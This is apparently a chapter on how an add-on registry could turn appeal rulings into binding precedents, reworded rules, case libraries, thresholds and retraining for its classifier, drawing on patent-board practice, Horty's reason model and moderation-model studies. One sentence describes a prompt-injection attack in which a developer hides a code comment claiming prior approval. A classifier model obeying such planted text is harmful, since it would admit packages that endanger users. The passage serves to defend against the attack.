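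Before September 2018, a decision could become precedent only if a majority of the board's members, who included more than 270 judges, voted for it and the office's Director approved, as Pearson recounts on the PTAB Litigation Blog. The board designated 12 precedents from 2013 to 2018. After it dropped the vote, it nearly matched that number in ten months, according to *Revised PTAB procedure and desire for clarity* (2019), an article from the law firm Leydig. Given this, ACUS's advice that designation should not take too much time or money seems sensible.

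Under PTAB's *Standard Operating Procedure 2 (Revision 10)*, which introduced the change, anyone, including members of the public, could nominate a decision. Nominators had to give their reasons and name any possibly conflicting decisions they knew of. After an initial screening, a committee of five senior judges could ask the whole board for comments, usually over five business days. The committee then voted on a recommendation to the Director, who made the final decision and could also designate a decision without any of these steps.

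The office issued a new version of the procedure in 2023. PTAB's *Addendum to Standard Operating Procedure 2 (Rev. 11)* (2025) provides for an advisory committee with one member from each of five parts of the office, and bars judges who sat on the original panel. A registry could copy that exclusion and the earlier requirement to name conflicting decisions, since both require few resources.

The board also has a weaker category, "informative" decisions, which judges should normally follow but may depart from if they can justify it. USPTO's *Precedential and informative decisions* lists both kinds by subject, usually with a short note on the issue or holding. Recent entries give the date of designation. Many entries cover only one section of a decision, and one covers a single paragraph. The page links to a form for anonymously nominating a decision or proposing that one lose its status.

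A decision can quickly lose its status as precedent. In *SharkNinja v. iRobot*, which became precedent in 2020, the board held that before agreeing to hear a challenge to a patent, it usually did not need to check whether the challenger had named everyone with a financial interest in defeating the patent. The Director, John Squires, withdrew the decision's precedential status on September 26, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Patent Chief Squires Withdraws Precedential Status of Decision*, 2025). About a month later, the office made a precedent of *Corning Optical v. PPC Broadband*, a ten-year-old decision that dismissed challenges for failing to name everyone with such an interest.

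Moving that fast lets an agency correct a mistake, but it also makes precedents less dependable. In January 2026 the office threw out a challenge that the board had already agreed to hear, because the challenger, the chipmaker Yangtze Memory, had not shown that it had named all the interested parties. Someone who prepared a challenge while *SharkNinja* was in force could lose for the same reason.

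Under the 2018 procedure, the board removed withdrawn precedents from its web page and notified the public. ACUS recommends that agencies mark overruled decisions in their indexes, track the later history of those decisions, and explain why they abandoned them. The ACUS approach is better for a registry, because an author who relied on an old precedent needs to know that it no longer applies and could mistake a missing entry for a broken link.

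### Writing a precedent

A ruling needs only to settle one case, but a precedent has to make sense to someone who has never seen the file. Suppose the registry's classifier rejects a tab manager that can read every page its user visits. The packaged code is also obscured, meaning that the author has scrambled it so that people can't easily read it. On appeal, the reviewer learns that the readable source is public and that the publisher is well established, and admits the add-on. The registry might publish this precedent:

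| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Material facts | The add-on has broad permissions and obscured code. Its source is public, and its publisher has had add-ons here for six years without a violation. |
| Rule applied | Rule 7, no add-ons that put users at unreasonable risk, in the version of March 2 |
| Reason | Anyone can inspect the public source, and the publisher has a reputation to lose. Together, these outweigh the risks from broad permissions and obscured code. |
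| Scope | Applies only if the reviewer can rebuild the package from the public source |
| What would have changed the result | A package that did not match its source, or a publisher with no record |
| Status | Binding from June 1, with links to any later ruling that distinguishes or overrules it |

The material facts are those that the reason depends on. The add-on's name and color scheme aren't material, and neither is its number of users unless the reviewer gave it weight. Deciding how generally to describe the facts is difficult. "A publisher with six years and no violations" might exclude one with five years, while "a reputable publisher" could include almost anyone. The registry can keep the exact figure in the facts and use a broader term, such as "established", in the reason. Later reviewers then have to decide whether five years is enough, but they know what the first reviewer saw.

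Reviewers often leave out the facts that would have changed the result, although naming them is a good test of the rest of what they wrote. A reviewer who can't name one probably hasn't identified the real reason for the ruling. Authors can also use this entry to see which facts they will need to prove.

### Horty's reason model

Lawyers have long had trouble explaining how a past decision can bind later courts and still leave them free to respond to new circumstances. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, by the philosopher John Horty (2011), offers an answer that a registry can implement in software. In this account, known as the reason model, a later court is bound by the earlier court's judgment about which reasons outweigh which.

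The model describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favor one side or the other. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a precedent as a triple

(*s*, *X*, *x*),

where *s* is the set of factors in the case and *x* is the outcome. *X* is the reason, a set of factors favoring *x* that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh all the opposing factors in the case.

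A precedent therefore ranks *X* above every combination of opposing factors in *s*. A later decision is allowed if the ranking it creates doesn't contradict an existing one.

For the tab manager, let *P* stand for public source, *E* for an established publisher, *B* for broad permissions and *O* for obscured code. The reviewer admitted the add-on because of *P* and *E*, so the precedent is

({*P*, *E*, *B*, *O*}, {*P*, *E*}, admit),

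and it creates the ranking

{*P*, *E*} > {*B*, *O*}.

Two reasons that outweigh both objections together must also outweigh either one alone, so {*P*, *E*} > {*B*} and {*P*, *E*} > {*O*}. Here is how the precedent affects three later add-ons, where *D* means that the add-on collects payment data:

| Later add-on | Factors | What the reviewer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code, otherwise the same | *P*, *E*, *B* | Must admit |
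| Also collects payment data | *P*, *E*, *B*, *O*, *D* | May admit, or may reject because of *D* |
| Unknown publisher | *P*, *B*, *O* | May admit or reject |

In the first row, a rejection would have to rank {*B*} above {*P*, *E*}, which contradicts the precedent. In the second, the reviewer can distinguish the precedent because nobody has yet compared payment data with the two reasons for admission. But the reason for rejecting must include payment data. Citing only broad permissions and obscured code would contradict the precedent, even though payment data could have justified the rejection.

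The third row depends on how the first reviewer explained the decision. If the reviewer had relied on public source code alone, the ranking would have been {*P*} > {*B*, *O*}, and the registry would have had to admit the unknown publisher's add-on too. A reason that cites fewer factors therefore sets a broader precedent. This can be dangerous because an attacker can publish source code as easily as anyone else. When in doubt, a reviewer who admits an add-on should list every factor behind the decision, so that the precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong.

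Lawyers more often describe distinguishing as narrowing a rule. They would start with "admit add-ons with public source and an established publisher despite broad permissions and obscured code", then add "unless they collect payment data". The narrower rule must still support the original result. Horty later showed, in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, that two such models of precedent are equivalent, though they look quite different. Horty prefers to picture courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, case by case. A registry can give authors the rule, which is easier to read, and let its software check the ranking.

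### Finding precedents that conflict

Suppose another reviewer, who doesn't know about the tab manager, rejects an add-on with public source, an established publisher and broad permissions, citing the permissions. This ruling ranks {*B*} above {*P*, *E*}, the opposite of the earlier one. If both become precedents, a third add-on with the same factors must be both admitted and rejected. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two inconsistent cases require a court to decide a third for both the plaintiff and the defendant.

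There is a simple test for such conflicts. Two precedents with opposite outcomes contradict each other if the reason for each was also present in the other case:

*X*₁ ⊆ *s*₂ and *X*₂ ⊆ *s*₁,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The tab manager had broad permissions, and the rejected add-on had public source and an established publisher, so these two conflict. A rejection based on payment data would not conflict with the tab manager ruling, because the tab manager didn't collect any.

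A library of 200 precedents, half for admission and half for rejection, has 10,000 pairs to check, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The registry can run the test whenever someone nominates a ruling, so the nominator doesn't need to know every possible conflict. It can also run the test on ordinary rulings to find rules that reviewers interpret differently.

The test can't show which ruling is right. The newer one might reflect a better understanding of the risk, or its reviewer might have missed the older one. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the date and the court to each case, and does not treat a ruling from the same day or week as binding, since the later court may not have had a chance to read it. A registry should likewise make a precedent binding only from a stated date after publication. When two precedents conflict, the group that designates them should choose between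 them or write a new one that explains the difference.

### Choosing the factors

The model's main weakness is that someone has to choose the factors in advance. For example, a criminal could buy an add-on from its established publisher and submit an update with broad permissions and public source code. If the registry's list has no factor for a recent change of owner, the case has the same factors as the first row of the table, so the model requires admission. This follows validly from the listed factors, but admitting the update could be disastrous.

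Letting reviewers add factors solves this problem, but because no two add-ons are identical, a reviewer who dislikes a precedent can always find a difference. A new owner is plainly relevant to whether the publisher's record is still informative, and a new icon is not, but the model has no way to distinguish the two. The registry could let reviewers use a new factor immediately to hold back a risky add-on, then have the designating group decide whether to add the factor to the list.

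Someone also has to decide whether a factor is present. The basic model records only whether an add-on has broad permissions, although reading one shopping site is much less intrusive than reading every page, including the user's email. The registry could split the factor into several levels, but too many levels would leave few cases similar enough for any precedent to apply. A language model could label the factors, but its mistakes would affect every comparison that used those labels.

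These limits are serious for automating decisions but less so for checking them. If a reviewer has to list the factors and explain why a new one matters, a colleague can challenge the explanation. If the ruling is unstructured, the same disagreement may be hard to find.

### Binding or advisory

Walker and colleagues summarize the usual arguments for binding precedent: it treats similar people alike, lets them plan, saves judges from reopening settled questions, and reassures the public that results depend on the law and not on who decides. The usual objections are that it gives past judges power over present ones and can entrench past mistakes.

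A registry can estimate how often its precedents would entrench a mistake. About 7% of the example registry's reversals are wrong, so a precedent chosen from them at random would have the same chance of being wrong. Panels of three independent reviewers would cut that to about 1%. Using a panel for every appeal would be wasteful, but it would be well worth doing for the few rulings that become precedents.

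Mistaken precedents for admission are the hardest to discover, because authors don't appeal when the registry admits their work. A mistaken precedent for rejection that kept out 40 compliant add-ons a month would produce 20 appeals a month if half their authors appealed.

But if the precedent binds those reviewers, they have to refuse all 20 appeals. The overturn rate for such cases would fall to zero, which would make the precedent look sound. Reviewers therefore need a way to object without disobeying. ACUS suggests letting first-level adjudicators refer a question, or a whole case, to the people who can set precedent. In the registry, a reviewer could hold an appeal and ask the designating group to reconsider the precedent. Several referrals about the same precedent would be good evidence that something is wrong with it.

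Advisory precedent handles disagreement more simply, because a reviewer who disagrees can depart from it and explain why. However, two authors with similar add-ons may get different answers. Reviewers also have to find and consider the relevant rulings, although the retrieval tools described in the next section can help. If reviewers ignore advisory rulings without giving reasons, the registry takes on the extra work of a precedent system but gets few of its benefits.

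For most questions, the registry should probably start with an advisory ruling and make it binding once reviewers have applied it to a reasonable variety of cases. The patent board's 2018 procedure allowed this by letting people nominate informative decisions for precedential status. Some questions are better settled at once, such as which file format authors should use. In those cases a consistent answer matters more than the best one, and waiting would only cause more rejections.

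Walker and colleagues found no developed theory among agencies or scholars of when an agency should overrule a precedent, apart from changes that a new statute, regulation or court decision requires. They suggest that an agency might keep a precedent, or overrule it more narrowly, because people have relied on it.

Authors in a registry also rely on past rulings, and one may have spent months building an add-on around the tab manager ruling. If the registry later decides that public source and an established publisher are not enough, it could apply the new ruling to new submissions immediately but give existing authors 90 days to make their code readable. It shouldn't allow this delay if the old precedent is letting in malware. Only the group that designates precedents should be able to overrule them, because a precedent that any reviewer could overrule would be only advisory.

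Reviewers may also be tempted to avoid an unpopular precedent by distinguishing it on trivial grounds. Practice then changes while the official rule stays the same, which misleads authors who read the precedent. The registry can check for this by counting how often reviewers distinguish each precedent and reading their reasons. If reviewers have distinguished a precedent in 15 of the last 20 cases where it came up, the designating group should openly narrow or overrule it without waiting for the scheduled re-review described in the section on rule drift.

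## Turning rulings into changed rules, case libraries and model weights

Reviewers must follow a precedent in later appeals, but the classifier will keep making the same mistake until someone changes it. The registry can reword the rule, add the case to a library that the classifier uses, move the threshold, or retrain the model.

Changes further down that list can have wider effects. Rewording a rule affects submissions under that rule. A library case can influence any submission that the software matches to it, whatever the rule, although one case usually changes few decisions. A new threshold affects every submission that scores near it, and retraining could change any decision the classifier makes.

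| Route | Time to take effect | How to undo it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the rule | Hours or days, mostly for testing | Restore the old text | The model reads the new words differently from the people who wrote them |
| Add a case to the library | Minutes, once someone approves it | Delete or relabel the case | One bad ruling affects everything similar |
| Move the threshold | Minutes | Move it back | Unrelated decisions change too |
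| Retrain the model | Days or weeks | Restore the old weights, which also discards everything else the model learned | The model learns from who appealed instead of from what complies |

Undoing a change only affects later decisions. If a badly worded rule lets in malware, restoring the old wording won't remove the malware from the computers of people who installed it. The registry should therefore usually make the narrowest change that fixes the error, and retrain the model only when similar errors recur in many forms.

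### Rules that a model reads

Some classifiers take the written policy as input each time they make a decision. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the nonprofit ROOST, describes a model that classifies text under a policy the operator supplies. A registry with this kind of classifier can amend rule 12 by editing a sentence, with no new training data. It should make the same edit in its public rules so that authors can follow the text the model applies.

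Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models that handle both text and images on 4,000 hand-labeled posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed enforcement rules to a short description of each forbidden category roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to human judgments.

Long policies need not be a problem either. The larger model in *AdaGuard* (2026), built to follow user-defined policies, was right 88.4% of the time with policies of 51 to 100 rules. But it named exactly the right set of broken rules in only 77.2% of cases, so a registry that copied the model's answers into its notices would fairly often cite the wrong rule.

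Adding a sentence to the policy doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each left about half of the 177 rules uncited, though some of those may not have come up. *LPG* (2026) tests this more directly by taking content that breaks a rule, deleting that rule from the policy, and checking whether the verdict changes to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialized for this kind of work, did so only 36% of the time. If the registry's classifier behaved like DynaGuard-8B, most of the old rejections would continue after the registry repealed the rule.

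It may also matter whether a change loosens or tightens a rule. In *SingGuard* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 74% of cases when a policy newly permitted something, and in 38% when it newly forbade something. Much of this gap is probably due to general leniency rather than trouble with new restrictions in particular, because the model also caught only 52% of the violations that its usual standards already covered. A registry with a similar model would still find it easier to loosen a rule after an appeal than to tighten one after an audit.

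Small changes in the wording of instructions can have large effects. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in one benchmark under the original instructions, and 49% under a paraphrase. On another benchmark, swapping the letters that stood for the two answers raised the share of violations that Gemma-2-9B missed from 6% to 46%. Results for other combinations of model and benchmark barely changed. These are small, older models, so current ones may be much steadier.

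Explaining a term more fully doesn't always improve a model's judgments. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, found that adding definitions improved some judgments and worsened others. Models often repeated the definition instead of taking the context into account.

Authors can also attack a classifier that reads text. A developer could hide a comment in the code saying that the registry has already approved the package, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. For reasons like these, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that a policy in a prompt is not stable enough on its own and needs thorough testing. The registry could adapt a test from *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which shows models the same image under policies that require different decisions. It could run the same add-ons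 under the old and new versions of rule 12 and check that the verdict changes only where it should.

### Rewording an ambiguous rule

Before rewording a rule, the registry needs to know which part of it people read differently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure this by asking a varied group of people how a rule applies to a set of difficult cases. If *x* is the average share of "permitted" verdicts on a case, the disagreement on that case is

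*d* = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*),

and the rule's score is the average of *d* over all the cases.

Suppose ten reviewers consider whether rule 12 permits an add-on to load code from the registry's own download server. If they split five to five, *d* is 1. If nine agree and one dissents, it is 0.36, and if all ten agree, it is 0. Dong and colleagues ask separately whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it, because a reader may answer no to both when the rule doesn't address the case.

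The scores are only comparable between wordings that the same people tested on the same cases, but that is enough to choose between two drafts. Language models can stand in for the reviewers to save time, and their scores correlated well with people's in the one domain where Dong and colleagues compared them. Asking a model directly how clear a rule is worked badly, because readers can disagree about a sentence that sounds decisive.

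He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, went further and automated the rewording. They had a language model read each rule in 12 ways adapted from legal practice, such as sticking narrowly to the text or following its broad purpose. For each case, they measured disagreement as the entropy of the verdicts,

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*),

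where *P*(*y*) is the share of readings that reach verdict *y*. With two possible verdicts, *D* is 0 if all the readings agree, 1 if they split evenly, and about 0.41 if one in twelve dissents. A second model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that produced the least disagreement.

They did this for five vague principles for chatbots and tested the results on 5,000 conversations they hadn't used for the rewording. For a rule about minimizing overall threats to humanity, average disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033. For the other four, it started between 0.265 and 0.345 and fell below 0.1.

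That consistency is impressive, but a rule that everyone misreads in the same way would also score perfectly. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule will be read as its author intended. One pair of wordings differed over whether a response must oppose torture or merely not promote it, which is a difference in policy. Most of the seven people who compared the final versions with the originals saw no substantial shift in meaning. Still, a registry should also check any new wording against rulings where it already knows the right answer.

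If the registry leaves a term ambiguous, its classifier may settle the meaning without anyone noticing. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this risk in court cases that depend on the meaning of a single word, such as whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a park's ban on vehicles. A judge would normally set out the competing readings and defend one, whereas a model may present its choice as fact. The registry could reduce the problem by letting the classifier answer "unclear" and list the competing readings, then sending those submissions to a person.

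### Case libraries against written guidelines

A case library lets the classifier compare a submission with past decisions as well as interpret the rule. Software converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. When a new submission arrives, the software retrieves the closest cases, and a person or a model uses them to decide.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared this method with written guidelines. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether comments should stay up, and 60 other people, from two groups with different experience of online toxicity, rated how toxic posts were. In one condition, participants worked from the guidelines. In the other, they saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked each as a precedent or not applicable, and the marked precedents determined the decision. The researchers also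 ran both conditions with language models in place of people.

Precedents did better in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points with people and by 20.8 to 32.9 with language models. The fifth, AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community where people ask whether they have behaved badly, showed no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suggest this may be because its moderators tolerate doubtful posts.

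After reviewing the cases, participants also gave their own final decision, which could ignore the precedents they had just marked. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made from guidelines. In AmItheAsshole, where precedents had not helped, free decisions were 20 points better than decisions made from guidelines.

This is some of the best evidence for making precedents binding, but Chen and Zhang's accuracy measure favors that approach. They counted a decision as right if it matched what the community or group had decided before, so a method that copies past decisions will do well even when those decisions were mistaken. A registry wants correct decisions, so it still has reason to try a ruling as advisory before making it binding.

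### Separating precedents from rules

Chen and Zhang compared precedents with rules, but a registry would normally use both. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured how adding precedents affects accuracy when the model already has the full set of rules. They used Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. In each test, the model had to name the rule a post broke or say that it broke none. The table shows how often the model was exactly right.

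| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and five precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and five precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit test set covering more communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points in the three tests, before rounding. Laya lost 1.4 points in the first test and gained 1.4 and 9.3 in the others, so a registry can't assume that its model will benefit. The absolute scores are also modest. Half the comments in the Reddit tests complied with the rules, so a model that never found a violation would have scored 50%.

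Jev scored higher in some runs with precedents and no written rules, reaching 72.5% in the six communities. But the task was easier in those runs, because Jev could choose only among the rules that the retrieved cases had broken, plus "no rules broken". The comparisons in the table are a fairer test because Mazzoni and Failla kept the answer options the same.

In another experiment on the Facebook test, they replaced the policy names with arbitrary codes. Jev with precedents alone did slightly better than it had with the real names (52.5% against 50.9%), which suggests that it was matching similar cases more than interpreting the policy. That is useful when the rulings in the library are right, but a wrong ruling will also spread to similar cases, whether or not it makes sense under the rule.

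### A library that votes

In *Case Law Grounding*, someone still had to judge which precedents applied. CaseLaw, a system built by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), selects them by calculation. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model first condenses a post into a structured record of its most suspicious sentences, main claim, topic, subtopic and style of expression. The system then retrieves the 16 closest cases in its library.

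Each case *c* has its own similarity threshold *τ*, and it votes on a new post *x* only if

similarity(*x*, *c*) ≥ *τ*.

The post gets the label with the most votes, and the average similarity of the voting cases breaks ties. If nine of the 16 cases are close enough to vote and six of them are labeled safe, the post is labeled safe. If none is close enough, the post goes to a person. Cases that depend on subtle hints get a higher *τ*, so they affect only very similar posts.

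Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, had moderators sort them into four levels of risk, and kept 5,000 of them for testing. They then introduced exemptions, for example for people describing their own heartbreak without generalizing about a whole sex. The exemptions changed the correct labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. Averaged over the four levels, these are the shares of posts that each system placed correctly:

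| System | Before the change | After the change | Information about the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84% | 83% | New labels on the affected library cases |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also retrieves examples | 79% | 66% | Policy text and an editable library, with no reported relabeling |
| Fine-tuned model | 77% | 66% | No reported retraining |
| Model with fixed examples | 65% | 54% | None in its examples, which deliberately stayed the same |
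| Llama Guard, a general safety model | 59% | 50% | None reported; it used its own categories |
| Model with the policy in its prompt | 50% | 46% | Policy text |

CaseLaw had the advantage of a relabeled library, so its lead after the change is less decisive than it looks. Rough arithmetic suggests that its closest rivals were still applying the old policy. A model that was 77% accurate before the change and ignored it would still be right on about 77% of the four-fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same. That is about 62% of all posts, plus a few more by chance, which is close to the fine-tuned model's score of 66%.

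The results therefore show that relabeling a library is an effective way to carry out a policy change, but they don't show that it works better than retraining on the new labels. CaseLaw's smaller lead before the change is the better comparison of the methods.

Its upkeep is a useful model for a registry. After a policy change, moderators search the library by similarity and keyword for cases the change might affect, correct their labels, and record each version. Moderators also recheck a sample from each batch of new cases, and the batch enters the library only if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels.

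### Which cases belong in the library

CaseLaw needed a large, varied library to score well. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of violations a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct, rose from 64.0 to 83.8 out of 100 as the library grew from 1,000 cases to 40,000. The score fell to 69.3 when the most common label outnumbered the rarest by eight to one. Filling three-quarters of the library with near-duplicates lowered it about as much.

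The example registry makes 14,400 appeal rulings a year, so collecting 40,000 would take almost three years, and many would repeat each other. The registry would do better to add one case from each group of matching appeals, along with ordinary decisions that people have checked.

Majumdar and colleagues found less benefit from examples. On randomly chosen Bluesky posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with examples of past decisions. The sample had fewer than 30 harmful posts, too few to detect a moderate difference. Examples also made one model run about 6.5 times slower, because it had to process all their images for every new post.

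They also found that examples typical of each category worked much better than those most similar to the new post. This seems to contradict the other studies, but the source of the examples may explain the difference. The similar examples all came from posts that Bluesky had flagged, while the harmless ones came from a separate collection, mostly of posts by established organizations. A borderline post would therefore have looked far more like the violations than the harmless examples, and the models did flag too many posts.

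If that explanation is right, a registry that fills its case library with rejections will get more rejections. The library needs examples of compliant add-ons that closely resemble violations, and successful appeals are an excellent source of them. For example, the package whose line 212 can never run is more useful in the library than a hundred obviously harmless icon packs.

The same power makes a mistaken ruling dangerous. The section on rule drift covers match lists, which can repeat one error many times over.

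### Moving the threshold

A threshold determines how much risk the registry accepts. As explained earlier, rejection does less expected harm than admission when

*p* > *C*_R / (*C*_R + *C*_A),

where *p* is the probability that the submission breaks the rules, *C*_R is the cost of a wrongful rejection and *C*_A is the cost of a wrongful admission.

The higher threshold described in the opening section would admit another 1,000 add-ons, 600 of which broke the rules. For that batch *p* is 0.6, so admitting it makes sense only if *C*_R / (*C*_R + *C*_A) is above 0.6, meaning a wrongful rejection must be more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful admission. That could be true for a rule on icon sizes but surely not for one on malware, so the registry should set a separate threshold for each rule.

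Appeals reduce the average harm of wrongful rejections by making some of them temporary. Suppose a wrongful admission does nine times as much harm as a permanent wrongful rejection, so the cutoff without appeals is 10%. In the registry, 45% of wrongly rejected authors win an appeal. If a quick reversal cuts the harm to a tenth, the average harm of a wrongful rejection falls to 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.1, or about 0.6 of the original, and the cutoff falls to about 6%. The registry should be wary of using this lower cutoff unless appeals are easy and fast.

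To apply the formula, the registry has to know how likely a violation is at each score. A score of 0.80 may correspond to a 60% chance or a 95% chance. To find out, the registry should have people judge a random sample of submissions from each narrow band of scores, including scores below the threshold. Appeals can't replace this sample because only 58% of appealed rejections break the rules, compared with 90% of all rejections. A registry that relied on appeals would underestimate the risk and set its threshold too high.

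Adjusting a threshold is a poor way to correct a single type of mistake. The classifier gave the add-on with the inactive line 212 a score of 0.91, against a threshold of 0.80. To admit it, the registry would have to raise the threshold above 0.91, which would also let in every add-on scoring between 0.80 and 0.91, including some that do run code from outside servers.

A registry can also use two cutoffs, so that software decides the clear cases and people decide the rest. In Mazzoni and Failla's test on Bluesky posts, Jev with precedents was right on 86.7% of all posts. Its accuracy was 94.3% on the 72% of posts where its confidence was at least 0.8. Laya's confidence was far less useful. In the six Reddit communities, it reached 0.8 in only 2% of decisions, and about half of those were wrong.

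### Retraining on rulings

Retraining takes the most work, but it can correct errors that nobody knows how to describe in a rule. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on large sets of examples still did better on complex tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. To retrain its classifier, the registry adds rulings to its existing examples, trains a new version, and compares it with the current one on cases left out of training.

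Training a model closely on one set of rules may make it less responsive to new ones. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.14 for Llama Guard, compared with 0.44 for the general model from which Meta built it. Supplying Bluesky's policy raised Llama Guard's score only to 0.24. However, Llama Guard normally checks conversations with chatbots, so this is only indirect evidence about a model that a registry trains for its own purposes.

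The registry also has to leave out reversals that don't show an error in the original decision. Besides new evidence and goodwill, Agarwal and colleagues list policy changes and actions on a whole account as causes of such reversals. For example, suppose the developer with the bank's license wins an appeal, and the registry trains its model to admit that file. The license isn't in the file, so the model may learn that bank logos are acceptable.

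Even correct rulings give a distorted picture because of the selective labels problem: a model trained on appeals sees mostly the work of people who chose to appeal. The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each ruling more heavily the less likely that appeal was. If submission *i* had a probability *π*ᵢ of being appealed, its ruling gets the weight

*w*ᵢ = 1 / *π*ᵢ.

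An appealed add-on that had a one-in-ten chance of appeal counts ten times, because it represents itself and nine similar add-ons whose rejections weren't appealed. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the rejection of submission *i* was wrong and 0 if it was right. The submission contributes *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ if it is appealed, which happens with probability *π*ᵢ, and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is *π*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ. The weighted total therefore equals, on average, the number of wrongful rejections. In training, the same weights multiply the penalty for each mistake the model makes.

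The difficulty is in knowing *π*ᵢ. Suppose companies submitted 2,000 of the registry's 10,000 rejected add-ons and appealed 720 times, while hobbyists submitted 8,000 and appealed 480 times. The chance of appeal is 36% for a company and 6% for a hobbyist, which gives weights of about 2.8 and 16.7. If 330 of the companies' appeals and 170 of the hobbyists' are justified, then, leaving aside reviewers' mistakes, the weighted estimate is

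330 / 0.36 + 170 / 0.06 ≈ 3,750

wrongful rejections, or about 38% of all rejections. The unweighted figure was 42%, and the truth is 10%. Weighting has corrected the mix of companies and hobbyists, but within each group, authors with good cases are still much more likely to appeal.

Large weights also magnify mistakes in rulings. If an author had a 1% chance of appealing, the ruling on their appeal counts 100 times, and so does any error in it. Operators often cap the weights to limit this, but capping brings back some of the original bias.

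Weighting can't help with add-ons that the registry admitted. Their authors have no reason to appeal, so *π*ᵢ is zero, 1 / *π*ᵢ is undefined, and the data contain no rulings to weight. A model trained only on appeals would learn a lot about where the registry is too strict but nothing about the malware it let through.

Random sampling solves both problems, because the registry chooses the probabilities itself. It already has rulings on all 1,200 appealed rejections, so each of these counts once. If it also reviews a random 5% of the 8,800 unappealed rejections, or 440 add-ons, it should find about 25 wrongful ones, each of which counts 20 times. The estimate is then

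500 + 25 × 20 = 1,000,

which is the true number, and the registry didn't need to know why anyone appealed. Reviewing a random 1% of the 90,000 admitted add-ons should turn up about nine wrongful admissions, each counting 100 times. Nine is a small number to train on or to base an estimate on, so the registry should pool several months' samples.

The two samples total 1,340 reviews, slightly more than the month's appeals. That is a lot of work, but a single sample can be used for retraining, setting thresholds and auditing.

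### Releasing a change, from draft to reopened cases

Whichever route the registry chooses, it should test the change on past submissions before releasing it. For example, in the appeal over line 212, the reviewer ruled that rule 12 covers only code that an add-on can run. After several similar appeals, the registry decides to add this limit to the rule.

The rule writers draft a new sentence: "This rule does not apply to code that is inactive in the published package." They ask a few reviewers to apply it to a dozen difficult cases. If the reviewers' answers differ, the rule writers rewrite the sentence.

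In a replay, the registry runs its classifier on last month's 100,000 submissions, once with the old rule and once with the new one, using the same model, library and threshold. It should also run the old rule a second time, since a language model may change some of its answers even when the rule stays the same.

**Count the changes in both directions.** The first draft changes 60 decisions. It admits 50 add-ons that the old rule rejected and rejects 10 that the old rule admitted. A net figure of 40 more admissions would hide the 10 new rejections. Two reviewers can check all 60 add-ons in a day, and they find that the draft isn't good enough:

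| Effect on last month's submissions | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Newly admitted, and complies | 43 | 42 |
| Newly admitted, but breaks the rules | 7 | 1 |
| Newly rejected, but complies | 8 | 1 |
| Newly rejected, and breaks the rules | 2 | 2 |
| Change in wrongful rejections | −35 | −41 |
| Change in wrongful admissions | +5 | −1 |

If a wrongful admission under this rule does nine times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the first draft prevents 35 units of harm and adds 45. The seven bad add-ons contain code that is inactive on arrival but starts when a server sends a signal. A careful attacker would use the exemption in just this way. The eight compliant add-ons mention inactive code in their documentation, which led the model to misclassify them.

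The second draft reads: "This rule applies to any code that a user, an update or an outside signal could activate. It does not apply to code that nothing can activate in the published package." This draft reduces both kinds of error. The writers had studied these 60 decisions before they wrote it, so the registry should also replay it on submissions from a different month.

During a two-week trial, the classifier judges every new submission under both the old and new rules, but only the old rule's decisions take effect. Reviewers look at each case where the decisions differ. The trial can reveal problems that the replay missed, such as a new development tool that changes how packages mark inactive code. It can't show how attackers will respond, since they haven't seen the new wording yet. Urgent restrictions, such as one against a new kind of malware, may have to take effect first and go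 through these tests afterward.

**Approve.** Someone who did not write the draft reviews the counts from the replay and the trial, then decides whether to release it. For a precedent, the group that designates precedents should make this decision.

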